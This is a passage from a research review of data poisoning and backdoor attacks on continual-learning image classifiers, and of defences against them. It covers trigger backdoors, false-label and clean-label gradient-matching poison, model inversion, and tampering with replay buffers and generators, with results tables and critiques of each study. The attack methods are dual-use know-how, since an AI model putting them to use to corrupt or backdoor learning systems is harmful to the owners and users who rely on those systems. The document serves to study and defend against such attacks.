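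Neither paper reports the attacked classifier's accuracy on clean images of the first task. The "forgetting" they report is therefore a backdoor, and the classifier may still have classified those clean images correctly.

This also explains why the reminders did not help. In a reminder, a clean 1 has the label 1, while in a poisoned sample, a 1 with the trigger has the label 0. The classifier can learn both because no reminder includes the trigger with the right label. More reminders would not change that. A buffer of clean originals also lacks such examples, which fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that a trigger from one poisoned task also worked on images from other tasks.

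### Old samples with false labels

Liu and Ditzler tested an attack that the reminders do contradict. Their attacker takes samples from the first task, gives them false labels and adds them to the data of tasks 4 and 5, without any trigger. The test images are clean, so a drop in accuracy is real forgetting. These are the results for the first task, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Method | No attack | 1% false labels | 3% false labels |
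|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation MNIST | Elastic weight consolidation | 63.2 | 60.8 | 41.1 |
| Rotation MNIST | Synaptic intelligence | 54.5 | 44.7 | 29.5 |
| Rotation MNIST | Generative replay | 93.3 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Split MNIST | Generative replay | 87.1 | 22.9 | 8.9 |
| Split SVHN | Generative replay | 71.0 | 35.5 | 20.1 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Generative replay | 78.3 | 76.9 | 71.9 |

(Synaptic intelligence is another regularisation method, which estimates each weight's importance during training.)

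Liu and Ditzler describe each Split MNIST task as a choice between two classes, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. With 1% false labels, accuracy on the attacked task was far below that, and with 5% it was 4.3%. Scores this far below chance show that the classifier had learned to swap the two digits. It still scored about 98% on the last task, so an owner who checked only that task would not have noticed the attack.

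Liu and Ditzler conclude that generative replay is more vulnerable than the regularisation methods, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. They tested the regularisation methods on a small fully connected network and generative replay on a convolutional one, which is better suited to images and may also learn more from a few false examples. Elastic weight consolidation had also forgotten much of the first task before any attack, so its accuracy had less room to fall. This earlier forgetting cannot fully explain the difference, because with 5% false labels on Rotation MNIST, generative replay ended at 16.5%, below the 33.0% for elastic weight consolidation, although it had started 30 points higher. Testing every method on the same network would show how much of the difference is due to replay.

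Split CIFAR-10 is the exception. With 1% false labels, the first task lost only 1.4 points, and the error ranges for the two results overlap.

### Poison with correct labels

Liu and Ditzler also designed an attack that changes no labels and adds no old samples. It relies on the fact that a batch of data affects the weights only through its gradient, so two very different batches with the same gradient have the same effect. The attacker first works out the gradient that falsely labelled samples from the old task would produce. Then the attacker makes small changes to images from the new task, which keep their correct labels, until their gradient is close to the first one:

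$$\nabla_\theta L(x'_{\text{new}}, y_{\text{new}}) \approx \nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{old}}, y_{\text{false}})$$

Here $x'_{\text{new}}$ is an altered image, $y_{\text{new}}$ its correct label, and $y_{\text{false}}$ a false label for the old image $x_{\text{old}}$. Training on the altered images moves the weights roughly as training on the old images with false labels would have. The derivation covers a single update without replay or regularisation. Because the gradients change during training, the attacker matches them at several stages.

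This attack did much less damage than false labels. With 5% poison, accuracy on the first task was as follows, in per cent:

| Benchmark and method | No attack | Correct labels, attacker knows the weights | Correct labels, attacker does not know the network | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation MNIST, elastic weight consolidation | 63.2 | 55.7 | 59.6 | 33.0 |
| Rotation MNIST, generative replay | 93.3 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 16.5 |
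| Split MNIST, generative replay | 87.1 | 65.7 | 63.7 | 4.3 |
| Split SVHN, generative replay | 71.0 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 14.7 |

On Split CIFAR-10, the version with access to the weights lowered accuracy only from 78.3% to 75.6%.

Liu and Ditzler write that the attack does the most damage when the attacker knows the classifier's weights, which is true on Rotation MNIST. On Split MNIST and Split SVHN, however, an attacker who had only an imitation of the classifier, with a different architecture, did just as well. Keeping the model secret may therefore be a poor defence.

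The large gap between generative replay and the regularization methods also disappears. On Rotation MNIST, the attacker with access to the weights lowered the scores of generative replay by 9.9 points, elastic weight consolidation by 7.5 and synaptic intelligence by 12.1. Whatever made generative replay so vulnerable to false labels apparently matters much less here.

The attacker's advantage is that the poison is hard to find. Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of a new task and let four standard outlier filters remove 5% of its data. The filters looked at features from the classifier as it was after the first task. The table shows how much of the poison they removed:

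| Filter | Digits, false labels | Digits, correct labels | Photographs, false labels | Photographs, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the class average | 96.4% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 4.5% |
| One-class SVM | 66.0% | 18.2% | 52.9% | 57.7% |
| Isolation forest | 81.7% | 6.8% | 59.4% | 2.6% |
| Local outlier factor | 29.8% | 7.6% | 16.5% | 2.9% |

Removing 5% of the data at random would catch about 5% of the poison, so most of the filters were hardly better than chance against correctly labelled poison. The one exception was the one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around most of the data. On photographs from Split CIFAR-10, it caught more than half of the poison when it used the classifier's features, but only 16.9% when it used raw pixels.

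If poison makes up 1% of the data and a filter removes 5%, at least four in every five images it removes are clean, even if it catches all the poison.

### Why the reminders lose to so little poison

The false labels took effect despite a hundredfold difference in weight, possibly because weight matters less than the number and variety of real examples. One per cent of a Split MNIST task is about 120 images, so the poison acts as a small replay buffer with the wrong labels. Handwritten 0s vary little from one writer to the next, as do 1s, so 120 examples are enough to teach a model to tell the two digits apart, or to confuse them.

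If that is right, the attack should weaken as the images get more varied, and it does. With 1% false labels, the first task lost 64 points on Split MNIST, 35 on house numbers and 1 on Split CIFAR-10. Photographs of aeroplanes and cars vary so much that the classifier can memorise a hundred mislabelled ones as exceptions, with little effect on how it labels the rest.

The poison also has an advantage because the mislabelled digits are real, like the test images, while the reminders come from a generator. A classifier that can tell the two apart could keep the correct labels for generated digits and apply the false ones to real digits. Meng and colleagues found a related problem without an attacker, when their classifier confused old and new classes because only the old images were artificial. But this can be at most part of the explanation, because generated photographs are usually easier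 to recognise as artificial than generated digits, so this effect alone would cause more damage on Split CIFAR-10 than on digits.

The other candidate is specific to generative replay and concerns the labels of the reminders. Since the saved classifier supplies these labels in the standard method, an attack on one task could spoil the reminders for the next:

1. False labels in task 4 damage the classifier's knowledge of task 1.
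2. The system saves the damaged classifier.
3. During task 5, the generator produces good images of task 1, but the saved classifier labels some of them wrongly.
4. The new classifier learns these wrong labels from the reminders.

Mislabeled generated samples could far outweigh the attacker's own samples in training. Suppose, for illustration, that after task 4 the classifier mislabels 30% of the samples generated for the first task. In task 5, the first task's samples carry a fifth of the loss weight, so the mislabeled ones carry 6%, thirty times the 0.2% carried by the attacker's samples. Replay would also keep training the classifier on wrong labels in later tasks, even if the attacker stopped. Using the classifier's predicted probabilities as labels would not help much, because they come from the same damaged classifier.

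A buffer does not have this weakness, because a later attack can change the classifier but not the labels (or, in DER++, the outputs) already stored.

This feedback is an inference from the procedure, and none of the attack studies has tested it. Liu and Ditzler poisoned two tasks in a row, so it could have occurred in their experiment, but they did not check the labels of the reminders. The trigger attack evidently does not need feedback, because the backdoor worked almost perfectly when only the last task contained poison and the classifier that labelled the reminders was still clean. With the success rate already that high, the results for poison in every later task cannot show whether feedback adds anything.

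A simple experiment could settle the question for false labels by using a copy of the classifier saved before the attack to label the first task's reminders in both poisoned tasks. If accuracy on the first task recovered, feedback was the main cause; if not, the 120 or so real images were enough by themselves.

The generator is probably not the cause in this case, because it trains only on images, and a 0 with a false label is still a normal picture of a 0. The attack therefore differs from Kang and colleagues' attack, which depends on the generator losing triggers. With a conditional generator, which learns images and labels together, false labels could enter the memory directly.

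### An attack on learners with a buffer

Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2024), in *BrainWash*, attacked exact replay. Their attacker has a copy of the classifier and the data of the next task but no data from earlier ones. The attack has two stages:

1. The attacker reconstructs rough substitutes for the old images by adjusting artificial ones until the classifier confidently assigns them to an old class. This is called model inversion.
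2. The attacker adds noise to the new task's images, chosen so that ordinary training on them raises the loss on the substitutes as much as possible. The labels stay correct.

The attacker does not need to know how the victim protects old tasks. In the second stage, the attacker imitates training without any such protection.

Most of the experiments test regularisation methods on Split CIFAR-100, with ten tasks and the task known at test time. With elastic weight consolidation, backward transfer fell from −5.2 to −29.1 points when the designed noise was added to all of the last task's data. Random noise of the same strength lowered it to −12.2, so noise alone accounts for about 7 points of the 24-point drop, and its design for the rest.

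For exact replay, Abbasi and colleagues used class-incremental learning and a buffer of 1,000 images, or about 11 for each of the 90 old classes. They tested plain experience replay and ER-ACE, a variant that keeps new classes from pushing down the outputs for old ones. Some attackers could also read the buffer, though not change it:

| Method | Attacker | Backward transfer | Accuracy on the last task |
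|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | None | −18.9 | 71.2% |
| Experience replay | Cannot read the buffer | −23.1 | 53.8% |
| Experience replay | Can read the buffer | −27.7 | 49.5% |
| ER-ACE | None | −9.8 | 80.1% |
| ER-ACE | Cannot read the buffer | −16.6 | 55.1% |
| ER-ACE | Can read the buffer | −17.0 | 55.9% |

The attack starts only with the last task, so the accuracy on each earlier task just after learning it should be the same in every row, and the two columns can be combined. Across all ten tasks, final average accuracy with experience replay fell by about 5.5 points when the attacker could not read the buffer and by 10.1 when the attacker could. With ER-ACE, it fell by 8.6 and 8.9 points, respectively.

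Replaying correct, real examples therefore did not stop the attack. But the old tasks lost only 4 to 9 extra points of accuracy, while the new task lost 17 to 25. These attackers did not try to limit the damage to the new task, and an owner who monitored it would probably have noticed. Abbasi and colleagues also designed a cautious attacker who tries to preserve accuracy on the new task, but they tested it only on regularisation methods.

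The buffer seems to have reduced the damage, since elastic weight consolidation lost 24 extra points. But the test of elastic weight consolidation was task-incremental, and the replay learners were already forgetting a good deal without any attack. The replay tests also had no control with random noise, and noise alone might account for much of such small losses.

The evidence is mixed on how much an attacker gains from reading the buffer. Access doubled the extra forgetting the attack caused for experience replay but made almost no difference for ER-ACE. With elastic weight consolidation, real old images worked no better than reconstructed ones (28.2 points of forgetting against 28.8). An attacker can apparently learn enough about the old tasks from the classifier itself, so keeping the buffer secret would not stop this attack.

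Abbasi and colleagues tested only one buffer size and note that other sizes could give very different results. A larger buffer would hold more varied examples from old tasks, which should make it harder for poisoned new data to make the model forget those tasks.

### Corrupting one whole task

The two attacks on old tasks in *PACOL* and the one in *BrainWash* all require some knowledge of the old data or the model. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker without such knowledge in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. Their attacker supplies the data for a single task, knows nothing about the other tasks, and applies ordinary image corruptions such as blur while leaving the labels correct.

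In one version, the attacker blurs every image in the task. In the other, called a bait attack, the attacker blurs only the images in half of the classes. The classifier can then separate the classes by sharpness without learning much about what the objects look like.

Pawlak and colleagues mostly studied learners without stored samples, such as Learning without Forgetting, which trains the new network to match the old one's outputs on the new task's images. They also tested a learner with a buffer of 2,000 images. For class-incremental Split CIFAR-10 with poison in the third of five tasks, these are the final accuracies on clean test images, in per cent:

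| Learner | Third task's training images | Earlier tasks | Third task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | Clean | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Both classes blurred | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | One class blurred | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Buffer of 2,000 images | Clean | 73.9 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 79.1 |
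| Buffer of 2,000 images | Both classes blurred | 74.7 | 0.0 | 86.9 | 64.6 |
| Buffer of 2,000 images | One class blurred | 73.8 | About 35 | 86.9 | 71.3 |

(The figure of about 35 follows from the other results in its row.)

Without stored samples, the bait attack lowered performance by 18.5 points on the earlier tasks and 13.7 points on the later ones. With a buffer of stored samples, the losses in both groups were negligible. This is the clearest evidence that replaying real samples can protect old tasks from poisoned data in a new one.

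The poisoned third task itself did worse with the buffer. When both of its classes were blurred, accuracy on that task fell to zero, compared with 39.9% for the learner without stored samples. This was probably because the buffer's images of old classes were sharp and the new images were blurred, so the classifier could learn that any sharp picture belongs to an old class. It then misclassified the task's sharp test images. Training on all the data at once gave nearly the same result, with 0.1% accuracy on the blurred task.

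Pawlak and colleagues point out that their design favours the buffer. The attacker can poison only one task, so every stored sample from an earlier task is certain to be clean, which no real system could assume. The attack also needs a lot of poisoned data. Blurring 80% of the images in half of the classes did much less harm than blurring all the images in those classes. Poisoning that much data is realistic only if one supplier provides a whole task, which can happen more easily in continual learning than in training on one large dataset.

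Checking accuracy on the new task is a poor safeguard here. An owner normally sets aside part of the new data for validation, so if the supplier has blurred the data, the validation images are blurred too. The classifier does reasonably well on them and badly on clean images, which the owner does not have.

Pawlak and colleagues therefore propose to judge the whole task by its effect on the network:

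1. Save the classifier before each new task.
2. After training, measure how much each layer's average response to the task's images has changed.
3. Add up these changes from layer to layer. The total tends to grow faster for a poisoned task.
4. If it grows faster than it did for a clean task early in the sequence, restore the saved classifier and skip the new task.

With the simplest threshold, this test caught 80% of the tasks with blur in every class but only 60% of the bait attacks, which were more damaging. It also wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean tasks. A stricter threshold caught 80% of the bait attacks but rejected 20% of the clean tasks.

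The paper reports that 8% of the tasks in this evaluation contained poison, but its percentages are consistent with 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, or 31% poisoned. The share of poisoned tasks affects how far an owner can trust an alarm. If it were 8%, the simplest threshold would catch 48 of the 80 bait attacks in 1,000 tasks and reject about 20 clean tasks. Roughly three in ten alarms would be false, and each false alarm would make the system lose everything it had learned from that task.

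Pawlak and colleagues did not try the test on attacks that poison 1% of a task, like those of Umer and Polikar. Such attacks probably change the average response much less. Besides restoring the classifier, a replay system would also have to restore the generator from before the poisoned task or remove that task's samples from the buffer. Otherwise, the classifier would learn the poison again from replayed data during the next task.

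### How far the two memories can be compared

No study here tests the same poison on both a buffer and a generator. Umer and Polikar, and Liu and Ditzler, tested generative replay with small amounts of poison, mostly on digits. Abbasi and colleagues, and Pawlak and colleagues, tested buffers on photographs, with half or all of one task poisoned. Because these experiments differ so much, the fall from 87% to 23% under generative replay and the loss of 4 to 9 points with a buffer do not show which memory is more vulnerable.

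We expect a clean buffer to protect old tasks no better than a generator does against trigger attacks, because neither memory contains a triggered image with the right label. The buffer should do better against false labels, because it replays real images whose labels a later attack cannot change.

How much better exact replay resists this attack probably depends on the size of its buffer. In Split MNIST, with 100 stored images per digit and equal batches of old and new data, the stored 0s and 1s carry an eighth of the weight in the loss during the fifth task. False labels on 1% of the new data carry a two-hundredth, so the stored images have 25 times their weight. There are also 200 different correct images against about 120 false ones. With only one stored image per digit, the weights stay the same, but there are only two different correct images against the same 120 or so false ones. If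 variety matters as much as the results on digits and photographs suggest, the attack could succeed against the smaller buffer.

The buffer's one disadvantage would be that it keeps false labels permanently. If the attack began in task 4, about two of the mislabelled images would probably enter the buffer. In generative replay, the saved classifier gives every generated image a new label, which can correct an isolated mistake but can also spread a common one.

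An experiment could test these predictions by repeating Liu and Ditzler's false-label attack with the same convolutional network, one generator and several buffer sizes. It would also show whether generative replay is the more vulnerable method or has only been tested against the more effective attack.

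## Tampering with the memory, and removing poison from it

An attacker who poisons training data can only influence a replay memory indirectly. An intruder with access to the stored files can change what the classifier rehearses directly, and the two kinds of memory offer different targets:

| Target | What an intruder can change | What the classifier then rehearses |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer: samples | The content of single records | The altered sample, in every later replay |
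| Buffer: labels and stored outputs | The answer attached to a record | A genuine sample with a wrong answer |
| Buffer: selection | Which records the program draws | Genuine samples in the wrong proportions |
| Generator: weights | What the generator produces | Altered samples, possibly from every old task |
| Generator: training code | What the generator learns from now on | Altered samples from later tasks |
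| Generator: origin | A downloaded model, before the owner receives it | Altered samples from the start |
| Saved classifier, in generative replay | The labels of generated samples | Realistic samples with wrong labels |

An attacker can change a label in a buffer without knowing any machine learning, but needs that knowledge to retrain a generator. Retraining the generator, however, can spoil the samples of every old task, not just one record.

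*Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) showed that an intruder who controls only which stored samples the program replays can increase forgetting.

### Flipping every label in a buffer

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* reports the most drastic test of direct tampering. Its detector learns to sort network traffic into eight classes, normal connections and seven kinds of attack, in four tasks of two classes each. The intruder can edit the buffer but not the classifier. After each task, they give every stored record a wrong label, chosen at random from the other classes in the buffer.

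| Memory | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean buffer | 0.9995 | 0.9957 |
| Buffer with 1% of each class, all labels flipped | 0.0053 | 0.2074 |
| Buffer with 5% of each class, all labels flipped | 0.0052 | 0.2244 |
| Buffer with 10% of each class, all labels flipped | 0.0052 | 0.2077 |
| No replay | 0.0052 | 0.0014 |

(Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the eight classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.)

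The percentages are the size of the buffer, not the share of labels that the intruder flipped. Even the smallest buffer, 1% of the six earlier classes, added about 6,800 records to the last task, which has only 3,545 new ones. Roughly two thirds of the training records for that task therefore had wrong labels with the 1% buffer, and about 95% with the 10% buffer. This probably explains why the size of the buffer made so little difference.

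The last two classes make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test records, or 0.52%. An accuracy of 0.0052 is therefore what a classifier would get if it recognised only those two classes, which means the attack cancelled the entire benefit of replay.

The paper's macro-F1 scores cast doubt on its conclusion that the classifier could not learn even the current task and assigned almost everything to a single class. An average of 0.2074 over eight classes means that the F1 scores add up to 1.66, and a single class can contribute at most 1. The figures fit a classifier that learned the last two classes well, because their labels were still correct at that point, but failed on the older classes because their labels in the buffer were always wrong.

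An intruder who wanted to stay hidden would flip far fewer labels, but the paper did not test this. It did test a less noticeable attack on the same buffer, the backdoor mentioned earlier, which makes the detector accept malicious traffic as normal when packet timing follows a certain pattern. Overall accuracy stayed between 0.9776 and 0.9992. The attack success rate was between 95% and 100% in six of nine measurements. The other three were 150%, 199% and 220%, because the estimation method also counted errors that the newly triggered records had not caused, so the exact success rate is uncertain, although the backdoor clearly worked.

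Macro-F1 fell to 0.9047 with the 5% buffer and 0.8933 with the 10% buffer, so an owner who checked each class separately might have noticed the backdoor. However, an eighth of that score depends on the rarest class, which has only two test records. All these results come from one dataset and one training run per setting.

### Poisoning stored samples from outside

In *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?*, Perla, Hossain and colleagues (2025) targeted the stored samples of six learners without access to the learners' weights or training data. The attacker sees only the class a learner assigns to an image, not the confidence scores. The attacker trains an imitation network on other photographs and computes faint noise that makes this network misclassify an image. Such noise often causes other networks to misclassify the image too.

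The learners trained on ten tasks of CIFAR-100. The results below are averages over 20 combinations of imitation network and type of noise, worked out from the paper's detailed results:

| Learner | Altered images that fooled it | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 53.8% | 9.0 |
| DER | 48.1% | 7.7 |
| MEMO | 47.8% | 7.0 |
| iCaRL | 53.2% | 2.7 |
| FOSTER | 50.5% | 0.8 |
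| WA | 23.4% | −3.0 |

(This DER adds a new part to the network for each task and has nothing to do with the DER that stores past outputs.)

The noise fooled iCaRL and plain replay about equally often, but plain replay lost more than three times as much accuracy. This may be because iCaRL, FOSTER and WA also train the network to match its own earlier outputs, which limits how much a few poisoned records can change it. The other three learners rely more on the stored labels.

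WA's negative figure means its accuracy rose slightly on average. Perla and colleagues explain that some learners resisted the attack in early tasks but became vulnerable later, so a good average can hide the later damage.

When the attacker trained the imitation network on CIFAR-100 itself, plain replay lost 7.8 points, slightly less than before. Keeping the training data secret would therefore have given no protection. Perla and colleagues did not test any generators, so their results don't show whether generative replay would resist this attack better.

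### Tampering with a generator

None of the studies discussed here altered the weights of a generator used for replay. The nearest evidence comes from generators outside continual learning, in which researchers have planted backdoors. An attacker can then control the output image by placing a trigger in the generator's input, which may be an image or the random numbers the generator starts from.

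Such a backdoor alone would be of little use against replay, because the owner's program draws the random numbers and would hardly ever draw the trigger by chance. The attacker would also have to control the part of the program that draws them.

A generator that adds a pattern to many of its images, regardless of its random input, would be more dangerous. Pan and colleagues trained poisoned diffusion models that did this, and some classifiers trained on the models' images learned the backdoor. But their experiment involved only one round of generation and no sequence of tasks.

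How long the damage lasts would depend on the type of generative replay. A frozen generator would keep producing the pattern at full strength, while one that learns every task could pass it on to its next version or gradually lose it.

What the intruder has to tamper with also depends on where the labels come from. If a clean saved classifier labels the images, it will usually label a picture of a dog as a dog, with or without the pattern, so the intruder may have to tamper with both the generator and the classifier. With a conditional generator, tampering with the generator alone could be enough.

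### Integrity checks

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters even one bit. The program can compute a hash for each sample that enters the buffer and check it again before replay. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for a buffer of 500 CIFAR-10 images take up 16 KB, or about 1% of the space the images take up.

Each record's hash should cover the sample, its label and any stored outputs together. If each part had its own hash, an intruder could swap the labels of two records without changing any of the hashes. A signed list of all the hashes would also reveal deleted or duplicated records. The owner has to keep the signing key where the intruder can't access it.

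The intrusion-detection paper recommends protecting the buffer's integrity, searching it for unusual records and periodically rechecking its labels, but tests none of these measures. Hashes would expose its label-flipping attack if the intruder edited the stored files. The paper also considers an intruder who compromises the labelling system that feeds the buffer. The wrong labels would then arrive before the program computed the hashes, so every hash check would pass. Hashes also cannot reveal a manipulated selection of records, because the records themselves stay the same.

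The same check works for a generator's weights, but it detects less. A frozen generator's hash should never change, so anyone who downloads one can compare its hash with the one the publisher lists. A match proves that the file is the one the publisher released, but that file may itself contain poison. A generator that learns every task gets new weights each time, so its hash can reveal tampering only between training sessions.

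### Looking for poison in samples

People can look through all 500 images in a buffer and correct the labels. A generator's weights tell them nothing readable about poison, so they have to judge it by its samples. Suppose that one in every 1,000 generated images is bad. The chance that 1,000 test images contain no bad ones is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The owner would therefore miss the problem more than a third of the time, even if people recognised every bad image they saw. In the earlier example, balanced replay over ten tasks generates 225,000 images, of which about 225 would be bad.

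Activation clustering can help find triggers that people overlook. It groups the samples of each class by the responses they produce inside a network. Images with a trigger often form a separate group, because the network responds to the trigger as well as the object. Zhong and colleagues found that this method detected the fixed checkerboard patch used as the trigger in their attack on continual learners. The method works on any collection of labelled samples, so an owner could apply it to incoming data, a buffer or a generator's output.

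Poison without a fixed pattern is harder to find. Most of the filters that Li and Ditzler tried in *PACOL* missed the correctly labelled poison. Kang and colleagues' outlier filter removed many generated images but did not restore accuracy on old tasks.

### Tracing samples to their source

A buffer can also record who supplied each sample. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the owner can delete all of that supplier's samples. A generated image has no single supplier, because the generator has learned from every supplier's samples.

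*Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) uses this information without trying to identify the attacker or the trigger. Its defence combines several models, trained partly on unlabelled data, with techniques for estimating the correct label from multiple sources that may be wrong, and then filters out the false labels. In the paper's tests, the defence withstood several attackers at once.

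The study did not involve replay, but a system could apply the defence to new data before storing it or training a generator on it. The defence would probably do little against clean-label attacks, which have no false labels to filter out.

### Training with a decoy pattern

Umer and Polikar's attack hides a faint trigger in the training data. In a later doctoral dissertation, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*, Umer (2023) tries to defend against it by training the classifier on a second, clearly visible pattern that should overpower the attacker's faint one.

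The defence aims to make the classifier assign poisoned samples to the right class despite the trigger, rather than to find and remove them. The defender doesn't need to know which task or class the attacker has targeted, or the trigger's shape, size or position.

A journal version, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024), reports considerable improvements with both exact and generative replay on versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its defence is the only one in this section tested on both kinds of memory. A visible pattern may work particularly well with generative replay, since Kang and colleagues found that a generator reproduced a fixed white square almost perfectly.

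The approach depends on the attacker wanting to stay hidden. The decoy would lose its advantage against a visible trigger. If the attacker instead used old samples with false labels and no trigger, as Li and Ditzler did, there would be no trigger for the decoy to overpower.

### Purifying new data and recovering samples

The defence by Lin and colleagues needs neither a buffer nor a generator. It filters each task's data as it arrives, using a large pretrained image network that never changes. For each task, it adds an expert, a small set of new layers on top of that network, and freezes it once the task is over. The method works as follows:

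1. Mark as suspicious any sample whose label does not belong to the current task.
2. Sort the remaining samples of each class into two groups by their features.
3. Keep the more varied group and mark the more compact one as suspicious, because a shared trigger makes images more alike. If the groups are similar in size and the class is not unusually large, keep both.
4. Train the new expert on the samples that remain.
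5. Let the experts propose a new label for each suspicious sample. Accept it if the sample would change the classifier's weights for that class in nearly the same direction as a typical clean example.
6. Train the expert again on the clean and recovered samples together.
7. At test time, find the class average closest to the new image's features and use the expert for that class.

The "recovery" in the method's name therefore refers to training samples, not to repairing a classifier that already has a backdoor.

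Lin and colleagues poisoned 5% of each task. The table compares their attack success rates with those of two undefended replay methods that store 500 images. The persistent backdoor is the one that Guo and colleagues tied to important units:

| Benchmark and attack | DER++ | ER-ACE | Purification and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10, static trigger | 33.6% | 52.1% | 0.4% |
| Split CIFAR-10, persistent backdoor | 15.6% | 25.4% | 0.3% |
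| Split CIFAR-100, static trigger | 40.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Split CIFAR-100, persistent backdoor | 42.1% | 11.2% | 0.1% |
| Split Tiny ImageNet, static trigger | 22.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Split Tiny ImageNet, persistent backdoor | 29.8% | 68.1% | 1.2% |

Under attack, the method's accuracy on clean images was about 99% on CIFAR-10 and 91% to 92% on the other two benchmarks.

The comparison with replay is unreliable, because each figure comes from a single run and the other methods' results varied widely. On CIFAR-100, for example, DER++ had a clean accuracy of 39.8% without an attack and 61.8% with the persistent backdoor, and poisoning should not improve a classifier that much. Lin and colleagues' method also trained on each task for six passes, while the requested setting for the others was one pass.

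A test with three runs per version gives better evidence. It used the static trigger on CIFAR-100:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.2% | 0.08% |
| Without recovering samples | 91.4% | 0.14% |
| Without any of the defences | 89.9% | 27.5% |

The defences clearly work against this attack, but recovering samples made no noticeable difference. In a separate test that added one step at a time, recovery raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7%. That test did not yet include the final method of choosing an expert, which may provide much of the same benefit, so the value of recovery is uncertain.

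The attack may also have been unusually easy to detect. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker labelled the poisoned images as class 0, which belongs to the first task. In the other four tasks, that label alone would reveal the poison in step 1. If the main experiments also used one target class throughout, the same would apply to 19 of the 20 Tiny ImageNet tasks. An attacker who chose a class from the current task would avoid this check, and the method would rely on the groups in steps 2 and 3.

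Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, and that subtler triggers could make poisoned images hard to separate from clean ones. If poison gets through, freezing the expert preserves it. The filter could also protect a buffer or generator from poisoned data, but nobody has tested that combination.

### What theory can guarantee

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study when a defence is guaranteed to work. Their theory covers regularisation methods and attacks that lower a model's overall performance. A defence succeeds if the gap between the model's error and that of the best possible model shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows.

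The outcome depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how strong the poison is, and whether it pushes the model in a consistent direction or cancels out on average:

| Tasks poisoned | Strength of the poison | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Limited or unlimited | Consistent | No regularisation method can guarantee success |
| A fixed share | Grows with the number of tasks | Cancels out | No regularisation method can guarantee success |
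| A fixed number | Unlimited | Either | Their detection method succeeds |
| A fixed share | Limited | Cancels out | Success is possible, and their defence reduces the error faster |

A simple example proves the first result. Suppose that a model has to learn the number 10, each task supplies one noisy measurement of it, and an attacker adds 2 to every measurement. After each task, the model averages its old estimate with the new measurement:

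$$w_t = c_t\,w_{t-1} + (1-c_t)(y_t + \Delta)$$

Here $w_t$ is the estimate after task $t$, $y_t$ is the untampered measurement and $\Delta$ is the attacker's addition. The number $c_t$, between 0 and 1, rises with the strength of the regularisation. If the model keeps learning, its average estimate approaches 12. If strong regularisation limits learning, the estimate keeps part of its starting error instead. No choice of $c_t$ guarantees that the estimate will reach 10.

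In this proof, the attacker poisons every task. A buffer would not help, because every stored measurement would also be 2 too high. If the attacker reached only a third of the tasks, a learner with stored measurements from all of them could take the median, which would be close to 10 if there was little noise. Hu and Duan leave replay for future work, so their theory does not show how much a memory would help.

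Poison that cancels out does less harm because the model can average it away. Averaging over $T$ tasks can reduce a variance of $M$ to $M/T$, but if $M$ grows as fast as $T$, the error never disappears.

For occasional attacks, Hu and Duan's detection method compares the model's last two updates after removing the influence of earlier tasks. If the result is much larger than its recent average, the method discards both tasks, because either could be the poisoned one. They prove that the error is at most proportional to $K^2/T$ when the attacker poisons $K$ of $T$ tasks, so doubling the number of poisoned tasks quadruples this bound. The proof covers linear models whose clean tasks all have the same correct solution, and attackers who can change only the labels.

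The exact form of the method stores $3p^2 + 2p$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights. For a million weights, that is about 12 TB at 4 bytes per number. An approximation reduces this to a small multiple of the model's size.

The defence against frequent, limited poison strengthens the regularisation where the model is most sensitive. In the special case that Hu and Duan analyse, the error from the attack shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tasks, with either this defence or ordinary regularisation. The defence makes the error smaller but does not change how it depends on $T$.

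The experiments split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks each and included iCaRL as an example of a method that stores samples. When the attacker poisoned ten tasks, the detection method found all ten, and iCaRL did better than elastic weight consolidation. But when attacks were frequent, iCaRL did significantly worse than the regularisation methods.

Hu and Duan explain that clean stored samples stop the model from drifting too far, but that iCaRL has no regularisation to make it less sensitive to frequent attacks. iCaRL may also be sensitive to frequent attacks because they leave few clean samples to store. If so, a buffer would help most when attacks are rare.

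### What the defences need and where tests are missing

| Defence | What it needs | Not tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Stored samples, or weights that do not change | Any attack in these studies |
| Activation clustering, as used by Zhong and colleagues | Labelled samples | Input-dependent triggers |
| Contributor records, from Dawson and colleagues | The source of each sample | Replay of either kind |
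| Decoy pattern, from Umer | Control of the classifier's training, with either memory | Direct tampering with a memory |
| Purification, from Lin and colleagues | New data and a pretrained network, but no replay memory | Adaptive attackers and tampering with a memory |
| Task-to-task detection, from Hu and Duan | Recent versions of the model, but no replay memory | Backdoors and generative replay |

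### Repairing a system after an attack

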